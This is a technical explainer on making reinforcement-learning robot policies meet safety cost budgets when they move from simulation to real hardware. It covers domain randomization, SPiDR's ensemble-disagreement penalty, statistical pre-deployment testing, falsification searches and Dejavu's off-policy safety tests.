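Queeney and Benosman tested what happens when an engineer randomizes the wrong parameter. They trained one set of policies with varying pole mass or floor friction, then tested them with varying pole length, torso length or torso density, which had stayed fixed during training.

The share of safe policies was 55%, barely above the 51% with no randomization, and the average cost was 2% higher. Varying friction made the training data more diverse, but the robots evidently learned little from it about coping with a longer or denser body.

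An engineer who does not know which parameter will differ can disturb the robot's actions instead. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained a policy to move around safely while random noise or an adversary altered part of each action. A heavier robot or a more slippery floor also makes the robot move differently than intended, so disturbed actions can imitate several kinds of physical changes.

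Training used a single mass and friction, and testing covered 64 combinations, with each parameter between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. The table gives the expected cost at the worst combination. For random noise and the adversary, it gives the lowest result among six strengths.

| Task | Budget | No disturbance | Random noise | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 | 38.5 |
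| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 91 | 211 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537 | 90 | 166 |

Random noise sometimes helped a lot, but the simplest task was the only one in which any policy stayed within budget at every combination. Choosing the best noise strength after the test also makes the method look better than it is. A noise weight of 0.29 gave a worst cost of 3.2 in the simplest task and 859 in the hardest, where training without noise gave 537. Zubia and colleagues warn that each figure comes from a single batch of policies, so the results cannot show which strength is best.

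Zubia and colleagues prove that for any bounded set of possible target dynamics, there is a distance δ such that a policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the training ones is also safe in the target. The proof makes δ large enough to reach the most distant possible target, which in effect puts the real system back inside the set of training dynamics. An engineer still has to know how large δ must be, and they acknowledge that no safe policy may exist for a large δ. They also note that a formula linking the strength of the disturbance to δ exists only in special cases.

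These policies were meant to supervise a second policy as it learned a task under the new physics. The second policy acted until it incurred a cost, and the first then took over. With five hazards, 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a supervisor trained with noise kept violations close to zero from the start of learning. But in the one-hazard task, a supervisor that was safe at all 64 combinations when acting alone did very badly in the hardest conditions. One plausible reason is that a cautious policy can avoid costs without learning how to recover after another policy has incurred one.

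### Widening the throttle range

The clearest test of an unmodelled effect is the race car experiment by As and colleagues, in which the simulated test car has tyre forces that the training simulator leaves out. The cost of hitting an obstacle is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash has a much higher cost than a gentle touch.

Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the budget on the test car for all four throttle ranges tried: 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.1 to 0.9. The throttle parameter controls how fast the car can drive, so it is clearly connected to safety, but changing it cannot add the tyre forces that the simulated car lacks.

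This experiment does not settle whether a wide throttle range could be enough. All four ranges are centred on 0.5, so each widening added weak throttles as well as strong ones. The policies had to meet the cost budget only on average across the range, so low costs in the slow cars could have offset high costs in the fast ones. Requiring a policy to meet the budget in the worst case on the widest range might have forced it to drive slowly enough to be safe on the test car too, but As and colleagues did not try this. They conclude that a larger range may improve safety in some problems but is not enough when safety must be guaranteed.

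RAMU matched SPiDR on tasks with wrong parameter values but failed on the same test car, which also suggests that missing physics is the harder problem.

### When a wider range helps

Widening the range is the right response when a parameter's real value lies outside it, provided that some policy is safe on the wider range and the budget gives the new values enough weight. The braking vehicle becomes safe at a friction of 0.3 if the engineer extends the range to 0.3 and trains for the worst case, which lowers the vehicle's speed to 5.42 m/s. If the mismatch is in a parameter that the simulator holds fixed, the engineer should randomize that parameter too. For example, if the real brakes respond late, the engineer should randomize the brake delay.

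For an unmodelled effect, widening an existing parameter can work even though the simulator never reproduces the real physics. A worst-case budget carries over to the real system if

$$C^*(\pi)\le\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}C(\pi,\xi)$$

for the policy that training produces. In other words, at least one simulator has to be as costly for that policy as reality is. On the floor where friction falls with speed, the vehicle trained down to a friction of 0.3 stops in 4.4 m, because a constant friction of 0.3 is worse than the real floor at that speed.

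A real vehicle might pull to the left when it brakes and hit a wall. If simulated vehicles always brake in a straight line, no friction value can reproduce that accident. A wider friction range would slow the vehicle down, which might happen to prevent the collision. The simulated cost would not show the engineer whether it had, because this collision would add nothing to that cost at any speed.

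When the real system lies outside the range, the engineer can add the missing physics to the simulator or let the policy continue learning on the real system under safety constraints. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes the second approach with SOOPER, a method that starts from a previously trained policy. On real hardware, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout learning. This approach needs data from the real machine, so it cannot replace a safety check before the first run.

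## Penalizing states where the simulators disagree

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty to the cost wherever simulators with different parameters predict different next states. In the bound on cost in the real system, this penalty replaces the unknown distance between simulated and real dynamics. As and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2025.

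Earlier methods also penalized disagreement, but between models they trained on recorded data. SPiDR penalizes disagreement between the randomized simulators, so an engineer who already uses domain randomization needs to add little to their training setup.

### How the penalty works

1. Draw N parameter values from the training distribution μ and give each simulated robot one of them, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each robot, draw n more values, which define an ensemble of n extra simulators.
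2. At each step, run the policy to get an action a in the current state s. The robot's own simulator produces the next state.
3. Give the same s and a to the n ensemble simulators and record the next states they predict.
4. Compute the variance of the predictions for each coordinate of the state, and add the variances up.
5. Multiply the sum by a constant λ, add it to the step's cost, and store the result in place of the cost.
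6. Train on the stored data with any constrained algorithm.

In symbols, the new cost is

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where s′ᵢ,ⱼ is coordinate j of the next state that simulator i predicts. This λ is a fixed number that the engineer chooses, unlike the Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training. The policy then has to keep its expected total of c̃, averaged over μ, within the original budget d.

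SPiDR measures how far apart the next states are, whether or not the difference matters for safety. A simulated robot that might drift 10 cm sideways gets the same penalty in an open field as beside a ledge. R3C instead uses only the next state with the highest predicted cost.

For a numerical case, suppose the braking vehicle can choose how hard to brake, and a floor with friction f delivers the requested deceleration up to 9.81·f. The vehicle is moving at 6 m/s, a step lasts 0.1 s, and the ensemble has four simulators with friction 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With λ = 10, the penalties are:

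| Requested deceleration | Predicted speeds after one step (m/s) | v | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 5.70, 5.70, 5.70, 5.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m/s² | 5.61, 5.51, 5.50, 5.50 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 8 m/s² | 5.61, 5.51, 5.31, 5.22 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

The predicted positions also differ, but by at most 2 cm, which adds less than 0.0001 to v. Every floor has enough friction for braking at 3 m/s², so the simulators agree and there is no penalty. No floor has enough for braking at 8 m/s², so each prediction depends on the floor's friction. The vehicle's budget is 0.1, so a single step of hard braking would exceed it even though the vehicle has hit nothing.

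Every floor with a friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8 allows braking at up to 3.92 m/s². A vehicle that never brakes harder than that receives no penalty, and it can stop within 5 m from 6.26 m/s, the speed the worst-case budget allows. In this example, a large λ therefore makes an averaged budget about as strict as a worst-case one.

### Why a large enough penalty is safe

The main theorem of As and colleagues concerns an ideal penalty that depends on the true mismatch. It has four premises:

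1. The expected future cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. This holds for every policy, on the real system and in every simulator.
2. The Wasserstein distance W between each simulator's next-state distribution and the real one is finite.
3. At every state and action, the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest such distance over the range Ξ.
4. Some policy meets the budget with the penalty included.

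The proof is short. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch, and the penalty adds at least that much to the simulated cost. If the penalized cost is within the budget d, the real cost is too. This reasoning applies to any policy, so training does not have to find the best one, only one whose penalized cost really is within the budget.

The third premise uses the simulator farthest from reality, so widening the range can raise the required penalty but never lower it, even if the wider range includes a simulator that matches the real robot perfectly.

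The penalty in the third premise's formula is also 1/(1 − γ) times what the proof needs, or 100 times when γ = 0.99. A discounted total already adds up the penalties from all steps, so a penalty of γLW per step would be enough.

The difference matters in the counterexample with identical simulators, where γ = 0.9, the mismatch is 0.1 and the budget is 5.4. The smaller penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9. It raises the simulated cost of the more rewarding action from 5.4 to 6.3 and that of the less rewarding action from 4.5 to 5.4. These are the actions' real costs, so training picks the safe one. The formula's penalty is 9, which puts both actions far over the budget, so no policy satisfies the constraint. In practice the engineer sets λ by other means, so the extra factor has no direct effect.

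### From the true mismatch to a variance

SPiDR's actual penalty uses the variance v, because nobody knows the true mismatch. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi}W(p_\xi,p^*)\;\le\;\frac{2}{m}\,v+\Big(\frac{4D}{3}+2m\Big)\varepsilon+R_n.$$

This holds at each state and action. Rₙ allows for sampling error in an ensemble of n simulators. The premises below define m, D and ε.

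The proof compares the simulated and real next states with the average of the ensemble's predictions. If both usually land about as far from that average as the ensemble members do, the ensemble's spread limits the distance between them. This takes three further premises:

1. The real next-state distribution is close to the randomized mixture, meaning the average of all the simulators' distributions under μ. The KL divergence between them is at most ε. The same limit applies to each simulator.
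2. All states lie in a bounded region. Call its diameter D.
3. At every state and action, the ensemble's predictions lie at least some distance m from their own average, on average.

The third premise converts a squared distance into a distance. The variance v is in squared units, so a spread of 1 mm gives v = 1 mm² and a spread of 0.1 mm gives only 0.01 mm². Without a minimum spread, v could shrink much faster than the mismatch it represents. In the bound, the factor 2/m grows without limit as m approaches zero. As and colleagues call the premise mild because many real systems have process and sensor noise. But the simulators must produce the spread, and many robot simulators are deterministic once ξ is fixed. In the braking example, the spread is zero whenever the vehicle brakes gently.

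Deterministic simulators also violate the first premise. KL divergence is infinite when one distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the other. A vehicle braking hard on a particular floor ends up at one exact speed, but if friction varies continuously, the mixture gives any single speed zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite even for a real floor inside the range.

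With only four simulators that each predict a different state, the divergence from each to the mixture is log 4, or about 1.39. The bound's error term (the part containing ε) is then at least 1.8 times the diameter of the state region. No two states are that far apart, so the bound is uninformative.

An engineer can avoid this by adding noise to the predictions, but ε is small only if the noise is wide enough for the simulators' predictions to overlap almost completely. Most of v then comes from noise that the simulators share rather than from differences in their physics.

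The variance doesn't cover this error term, and adding simulators doesn't reduce it. According to As and colleagues, a suitable λ makes the penalty large enough. Under the third premise such a λ exists, because v never falls below m², but it may be enormous. Suppose m = 1 mm, D = 10 m and ε = 0.01. The error term is then about 13 cm. If λ is large enough to cover that error where the spread is 1 mm, the penalty where the spread is 1 cm allows for an error of more than 13 m.

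The allowance Rₙ shrinks as the ensemble grows, but it rises with the number of possible states, which is infinite for continuous joint angles. The theorem is therefore better seen as support for the idea than as a guarantee that a robot is safe. In their conference presentation, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic".

The counterexample shows that safety can depend on the exact value of λ. Its simulators are identical but random, so v measures only that randomness, about 0.24 for the more rewarding action and 0.25 for the other. With λ = 3.6, the less rewarding action has a penalized cost of exactly 5.4, and training picks it. A larger λ leaves no policy within the budget. With a smaller λ, the best policy sometimes takes the more rewarding action, which makes the policy's real cost too high. The example is extreme because its only safe policy uses the whole budget.

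### Parameters that stay fixed in training

If a simulator is deterministic, all the variance comes from differences in ξ. A parameter that training never randomizes has the same value in every ensemble member, so uncertainty about it adds nothing to v. Uncertainty about physics that the simulator leaves out adds nothing to v either.

Avoiding disagreement can make the vehicle less able to cope with an error that every simulator shares, as in the earlier case of brakes that respond at once in every simulator but 0.1 s late on the real vehicle. The vehicle that drives at 6.26 m/s and always requests 3.92 m/s² receives no penalty in simulation. In reality it needs 5.63 m to stop, so it overshoots on every floor. The vehicle that brakes as hard as each floor allows uses the extra grip on the better floors, so it overshoots on only 14% of the range.

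In other cases the penalty may help indirectly. As and colleagues mapped v for a cart balancing a pole and found that v generally rose with the size of the action. It was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences in physics soon lead to different outcomes. Penalizing v therefore favors gentle movements, which may also be safer when some other parameter is wrong.

### Six simulated tasks

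The main experiments tested this indirect protection, because nearly every test changed something that training had kept fixed. "Gear" here means a setting that scales a motor's output.

| Task | Randomized in training | Changed only in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swinging up a pole | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Two-legged walking | Motor gear | Torso length |
| Four-legged running | Two kinds of leg gear | Torso density, floor friction, a third leg gear |
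| Humanoid walking | Hip gears | Floor friction, knee gears |
| Navigation among hazards | Motor gears | Joint damping, mass |
| Race car | Parameters of a simplified car, including throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

As and colleagues trained five policies per method and task, with different random seeds. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on every task. On four tasks, including the race car, SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best reward achievable in the test environment.

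The "real" system was another simulator, so the researchers could also compare the penalty with the true difference in cost between training and testing. The average penalty was larger than this difference on all six tasks, though only slightly for the humanoid. This is good evidence that the heuristic can work where the proof's assumptions may not hold, but it covers only the mismatches that the researchers built into the tests.

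As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators on the two-legged, four-legged and humanoid tasks, and eight or more were enough to keep the cost within budget on all three. Training with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization. An ensemble of one has no variance, so it adds no penalty.

The penalty doesn't require the policy to see the full state. In one version of the pole task, the policy received only small greyscale images, while the program computed the disagreement from the simulator's true state. The policy stayed within the budget, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

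### The race car and the quadruped

The hardware tests used the remote-controlled race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres on the floor or leaving a rectangular area. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost of 1 on every time step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its angle limit. Legs that move too far can collide, which can damage the robot or make it fall.

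Each policy was trained only in simulation, then run five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. All Go1 policies received the same command sequences. SPiDR met the budget on both machines, while ordinary domain randomization met it only in simulation.

SPiDR's caution did not reduce its reward much. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm, PPO, and again only SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on the real robot.

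With RAMU's policies, the Go1 robot followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR's it completed every trial. This is a weak test of RAMU's risk weighting, because RAMU used its default settings and trained in one simulator without domain randomization. Comparing SPiDR with ordinary domain randomization is more informative, because they differ only in the penalty.

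### Tightening the budget instead

A simpler way to be cautious is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. With discounting, lowering the budget by b has the same effect as adding (1 − γ)b to the cost of every step. If γ = 0.99, cutting the budget from 25 to 5 adds a penalty of 0.2 to every step, whether or not the simulator is accurate there.

A uniform penalty works when the mismatch is equally large for every choice. In the counterexample, training with a budget of 4.5 instead of 5.4 makes the policy take the safe but less rewarding action. But if the simulator is accurate at low speed and inaccurate at high speed, a uniform penalty does not encourage slower movement. It can also reduce performance by making the robot cautious in the wrong states, according to As and colleagues.

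Training budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the cost on the real race car compared with ordinary domain randomization, but neither brought it within the budget. The solver did not find a policy that met the budget of 0, which is a known difficulty for solvers of this type. The failure at 0 may therefore be due more to the solver than to tightening the budget, and testing two budgets on one car cannot rule out that tightening works elsewhere.

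### Choosing λ

Since the theory gives no usable value for λ, As and colleagues recommend a procedure:

1. Record the typical size of v during training in simulation.
2. Choose a range of λ values for which λv is around 1, so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of an unsafe step.
3. Start on the real system with the largest value, and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget.

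They used this procedure in their hardware experiments. On the race car, they tried values from 45 to 65. At 45, the car met the budget and reached its goal.

The third step needs trials on the real robot, although the method is supposed to be safe without any. As and colleagues argue that a large enough first λ makes the first run safe, so the later trials only recover performance. This is reasonable if the first λ really is large enough, but they acknowledge that choosing it can require prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. The second step can't provide that knowledge because it compares the penalty with the cost of an unsafe step and uses no information about the real robot. A simulator with the wrong brake delay would therefore lead to the same λ as a perfect one.

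The third step also deliberately removes the safety margin. It ends with a policy whose measured cost is close to the budget, and because that measurement comes from five or ten runs, the true expected cost could easily be somewhat higher. An engineer who cares more about staying within the budget than about reward could stop earlier.

A λ that suits one setup may not suit another. If a parameter affects the next state in a roughly linear way, doubling the width of its interval quadruples v. For hard braking with λ = 10 and a large ensemble, widening the friction range from [0.4, 0.8] to [0.2, 1.0] raises the penalty from 0.13 to 0.51 per step. The penalty also depends on units, since measuring position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to v by 10,000. On one pole-balancing task, however, a λ of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every width of the motor gear range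 tested, with some loss of reward.

If λ is too large, it can leave the policy with almost no permitted actions. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100. To meet a budget of 25, the policy would have to keep to states and actions with a penalty of at most 0.25 per step, even if it never did anything unsafe.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* reports an independent test of SPiDR in which the robot sometimes stopped completely during the navigation task to avoid cost. SPiDR's average reward was about half that of ordinary domain randomization, and its cost was still slightly over the budget. Han and Feng say such methods are cautious because they emphasize worst-case scenarios.

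If the engineer can collect real data, a cautious policy may be only a starting point. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from SPiDR's policies to learn safely on the real system. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify the particular policy an engineer is about to run on a particular machine.

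## Testing a policy before it runs on the real system

The theorems behind RAMU and SPiDR concern training methods, and an engineer cannot confirm that their premises hold for a particular training run. Runs of the same method with different random seeds also produce different policies. The engineer can instead test the finished policy, and the result of a good test holds however the policy was trained. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which maps where robot policies fail as friction and mass vary, notes that domain randomization makes training more robust but does not evaluate the resulting policy across parameter values.

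### What 299 passes show

The simplest test uses only the simulator. The engineer draws N values of ξ independently from the training distribution μ and measures the policy's expected cost at each. The policy passes if every cost is within the budget d.

Let q be the share of μ on which the cost exceeds d. Each draw misses that share with probability 1 − q, so the policy passes with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. The engineer therefore picks N so that

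$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, N is 299. A policy that exceeds its budget on more than 1% of μ has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 draws. If a policy passes them all, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the budget holds for at least 99% of μ, which is a quantile budget with δ = 0.01.

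| Share of μ within budget | Confidence | Draws needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra draws, but covering more of μ requires many. The number of draws required doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 299 are enough whether there is one parameter or ninety-five.

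The bound comes from robust control, where engineers have long had to check one controller against many possible versions of a machine. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, explain that exact worst-case analysis is often NP-hard, and credit research groups of the 1990s with the first sample-size bounds. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, state the result in a form that needs no budget: with 95% confidence, at most 1% of μ has a cost above the highest seen in 299 draws.

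The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that a given policy is good. For example, if an engineer tests only bad policies, every policy that passes is bad.

### A policy fixed in advance

The calculation is valid only if the draws did not influence the policy. If the engineer trains 20 policies, tests them all on the same 299 draws and keeps one that passes, the draws have influenced the choice, and any unsafe policy among the 20 could have passed by chance. Alamo and colleagues show that the probability of error is at most the number of candidates times (1 − ε)^N. Keeping 95% confidence with 20 candidates takes 597 draws, about twice as many as for one.

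An engineer who retrains a policy after a failed test needs new draws of the simulator parameters, because the new policy may have learned to handle the old ones. If this cycle can repeat indefinitely, new draws are not enough, since each test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. Alamo and colleagues therefore use more draws in each successive test. For the same 99% and 95% levels, one version of their schedule uses 350 draws in the first test and 810 in the tenth.

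The scenario approach, an older method, designs the controller directly on the sampled parameter values and needs no separate test. However, the number of samples it requires grows with the number of quantities being designed, and its theorem applies only to convex problems. A neural network has thousands of weights and its training is not convex, so testing the trained policy on newly sampled parameter values is the practical choice.

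The program in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) adds any failed scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test with newly drawn scenarios. The scenarios are starting states and random disturbances, so the tests do not cover friction or mass. With ε and β both at 1%, the resulting policies for a cart balancing a pole and for a quadrotor passed. Four versions of a standard algorithm, all trained with domain randomization, failed. They broke a safety limit in 3% to 14% of scenarios for the cart and 5% to 48% for the quadrotor, although their training had converged.

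In the same work, two early quadrotor policies had passed for a small region of starting states, but neither completed a course in a more detailed simulator. Policies that had passed for a much larger region did, and they later flew the real quadrotor.

### An accurate cost at each draw

C(π, ξ) is an average over episodes, so a single episode per draw does not measure it. Suppose a robot falls in 0.1% of episodes on every floor and each fall costs 500. Its expected cost per episode is 0.5, ten times a budget of 0.05. A test with one episode for each of 299 draws would show no falls about 74% of the time, and the robot would seem safe.

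One remedy is to run enough episodes at each draw to get an upper confidence limit on its cost, and to add up the probabilities of error. For the braking vehicle, whose budget is 0.1, 321 draws with 99 episodes each (about 32,000 episodes in total) and no overshoots give 95% confidence that the budget holds for 99% of μ values. These episodes would take under ten minutes at the speed at which As and colleagues trained their policies, even with 1,000 steps per episode.

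In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) give a more refined version for problems with a finite number of states. They train the policy on one set of sampled environments and test it on another. In each test environment, they use recorded runs to estimate a range for every transition probability, then calculate the policy's worst performance within those ranges. Their theorem gives a single guarantee that accounts for the error from sampling too few environments and from recording too few runs in each. The engineer can also discard the worst few test environments, which improves the stated performance but raises the stated risk that the policy will fall short of it in a new environment.

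### Why passing does not establish a worst-case budget

A vehicle that brakes from 6.28 m/s overshoots on floors with friction below 0.402. These floors make up 0.5% of a uniform range from 0.4 to 0.8, so the vehicle breaks the worst-case budget. It still passes a test on 299 random draws from this range about 22% of the time. Passing more draws lowers the share of floors that could still be unsafe, but never to zero.

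Knowing more about the physics can help more than sampling more simulator parameters. If the engineer knows that less friction always means a longer stopping distance, one accurate test at 0.4, the lowest friction in the range, shows whether the stopping distance is safe across the whole range. Few robots with several uncertain parameters have a worst case that is this easy to identify.

Allowing no failures also has a drawback. The vehicle in this example meets a quantile budget with δ = 0.01, yet it fails the test 78% of the time. If the engineer decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs 473 draws instead of 299 for the same guarantee, and the vehicle passes about 32% of the time. Allowing more failures, with more draws, raises the pass rate further.

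As with any quantile budget, a pass does not guarantee the averaged budget either.

The guarantee also depends on μ, the distribution the test samples from. If wet tile is very rare under μ, the test will almost never include it. The engineer can test on a different distribution from the one used in training, such as one where slippery floors are far more common, and the guarantee then applies to that distribution.

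### Searching for the worst parameter value

Random draws are inefficient when failures are rare and the engineer has some idea where they lie. The earlier accident, which requires five parameters to each be in the worst fifth of their range, occurs in one draw out of 3,125, so 299 draws have only a 9% chance of including it. The engineer can instead search for such a combination deliberately, which is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes falsification as easier than proving safety and requiring fewer assumptions, because one failure is enough and the search need not be exhaustive.

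If the simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how its output changes with ξ, the search can follow the gradient. *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization* (Koning, 2024) does this for a pendulum with uncertain mass and length. The program runs the policy for a limited number of steps, adds a critic's prediction of the remaining reward to the reward collected so far, and changes the mass and length in the direction that lowers the total.

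The number of steps matters because the gradient over a run is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 1.05, the product after 200 steps is about 17,000, and if each is 0.95, it is about 0.00004. A short run avoids these extremes but relies more on the critic, so Koning gives the critic the true mass and length as inputs. The aim was to find hard cases for training, and using them improved worst-case reward compared with ordinary domain randomization, particularly when performance changed irregularly with the parameters.

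For a safety test, the search would follow cost instead of reward. Cost may be a poor guide, because both it and its gradient are zero on every floor where the braking vehicle stops in time. The distance left when the vehicle stops works better, because it shrinks steadily as the floor gets more slippery. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) uses a margin of this kind, which turns negative when the controller breaks its safety rule. The method needs no gradients. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next parameter values, and runs most trials in rough simulators that need little compute and only a few in the most accurate one.

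A search that finds a parameter value with a cost clearly above d proves that the policy breaks the worst-case budget. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The formula (1 − ε)^N does not apply, because each trial depends on the ones before it. A gradient search can also miss the worst parameter value. Suppose a robot shakes until it falls over only when its payload is between 4.1 and 4.2 kg, in a range from 0 to 10 kg. A search that starts at 7 kg and moves toward heavier loads would never find this failure, while 299 random draws would find it 95% of the time. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) adds that adversarial searches return a single failure each, and that methods that return several can be slow and explore unevenly.

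It is sensible to test a policy with both random draws, which can find isolated failures, and a search, which can find failures at extreme combinations of simulator parameters. Neither test can reveal a failure caused by physics that the simulator leaves out.

### Testing on data from an older policy

Real data can reveal such failures, but collecting it by running an untested policy is the risk the engineer wants to avoid. Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, avoids this risk when an older policy is already operating safely on the real system. It uses the older policy's recordings to estimate the cost a new policy, trained in simulation, would incur on that system.

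The estimate uses importance weighting. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut on 10% of its runs, at an average cost of 20, and a longer route at no cost on the rest. Its expected cost is 2. A new policy would take the shortcut on 25% of runs, so each recorded shortcut gets a weight of 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. The weighted average cost is 0.1 × 2.5 × 20 = 5, which is the new policy's real expected cost. The calculation doesn't require knowing why the shortcut has a cost, because the physics affects both policies in the same way and only their action probabilities enter the weights.

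For a run of many steps, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios so far:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad X=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\,c_t.$$

The average of X over the older policy's runs estimates the new policy's expected cost. This formula does not use the simulator, so a bad simulator produces candidate policies that are less likely to pass the test, but it cannot make an unsafe policy look safe.

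### A bound that can be checked at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid if it is checked only once. If the engineer checks the bound after every batch of data and stops as soon as the policy passes, the chance of a mistake is higher than 5%. Dejavu uses a bound that allows for any number of checks, based on an imaginary series of bets.

Let Y be X divided by its largest possible value, and let m be the budget on the same scale. The capital K starts at 1 and changes with each recorded run:

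$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The size of the bet, λₙ ≥ 0, has to be set before run n is seen. Runs with low costs raise the capital and runs with high costs reduce it. If the new policy's true cost is at or above the budget, the expected capital can never grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Dejavu accepts the new policy once the capital gets there. (It also makes a small allowance for costs after the recordings end.)

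### One error budget for many deployments

A company may replace its policy many times. If each replacement had a 5% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe one would eventually be likely. Dejavu instead limits the probability that any policy in the sequence exceeds the cost budget. In the experiments, this limit was 0.10, split into 0.025 for the starting policy and 0.075 for all later tests combined.

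The 0.075 is divided into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each time a new policy takes over, a new share becomes available, and Dejavu reserves part of it in case the next candidate is refused. The first test may therefore use an error probability of 0.01875, so its capital has to reach about 53. If the candidate passes, this allowance carries over to the next test and is increased to about 0.027. If the candidate fails, the next one is tested with an error probability of about 0.009, but its test can reuse the recordings already collected.

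The result concerns expected cost on the actual machine, not on a share of μ.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The "real" systems were also simulators, and the training simulators were deliberately too optimistic. Every unsafe step had a cost of 1.

| Task | Unsafe step | Budget | How the "real" system differed | Average real steps used |
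|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, less mass and damping | 9.57 million |
| Navigation | Inside a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, actions one step late | 8.65 million |
| Icy lake | On an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Dejavu stayed within its 10% limit on all three tasks, but 20 seeds provide only a rough check. If the true probability of an unsafe deployment were 20%, two or fewer of 20 runs would still be unsafe about a fifth of the time.

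An earlier method that also tests candidates on recorded data was safe but barely improved on the starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which trained directly on the "real" system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the budget. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

The comparison with SPiDR is hard to interpret because the two methods used different information. SPiDR trained without any real data, while Dejavu used millions of steps of it. But Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty on each "real" system, trying four or five values with three seeds each, and did not count those trials as data. On the lake task, As and colleagues' procedure gave a starting penalty of 120, which was so large that no policy could meet the penalized budget, and the final value was 5. SPiDR can also be used to train the candidate policies that Dejavu tests.

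### What Dejavu requires

Dejavu cannot protect the first run on a new machine, because it needs a safe policy that is already operating there. In the running and navigation tasks, the starting policy came from simulation with a much tighter budget. Tangri and Calliess chose how tight to make it by testing in the worst corner of the "real" range, which an engineer would not normally know. They then confirmed the policy was safe by running it 256 times on the "real" system, so an unsafe policy would have done harm during the test.

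The older policy must also choose its actions partly at random, with some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Even then, the weights can become very large. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the final weight is about 21,000. Dejavu keeps candidates close to the older policy and cuts off any weight above about 2.7. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cut-off, because cutting weights leads to an underestimate of the new policy's cost.

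This assumption did not hold exactly in the experiments. The average weight after cutting should have been 1, but it was 0.80 for running, 0.92 for navigation and 0.98 for the lake. If it were 0.80 at every step, the theoretical bound on the estimate's error would be 20 units of cost, compared with a budget of 5. The actual error was probably far smaller, given that the policies stayed safe, but the 10% guarantee does not strictly apply to these experiments.

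Tangri and Calliess call the amount of data the main limitation. In the running task, X could in theory be as high as 272, so a run with no cost raises the capital by less than 1%. Even if no run had any cost, the first candidate would need at least 427 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass. The 9.57 million steps for the whole sequence would take 53 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second. If the engineer uses the current policy's recordings to improve the simulator, they cannot test the resulting candidate on the same recordings.

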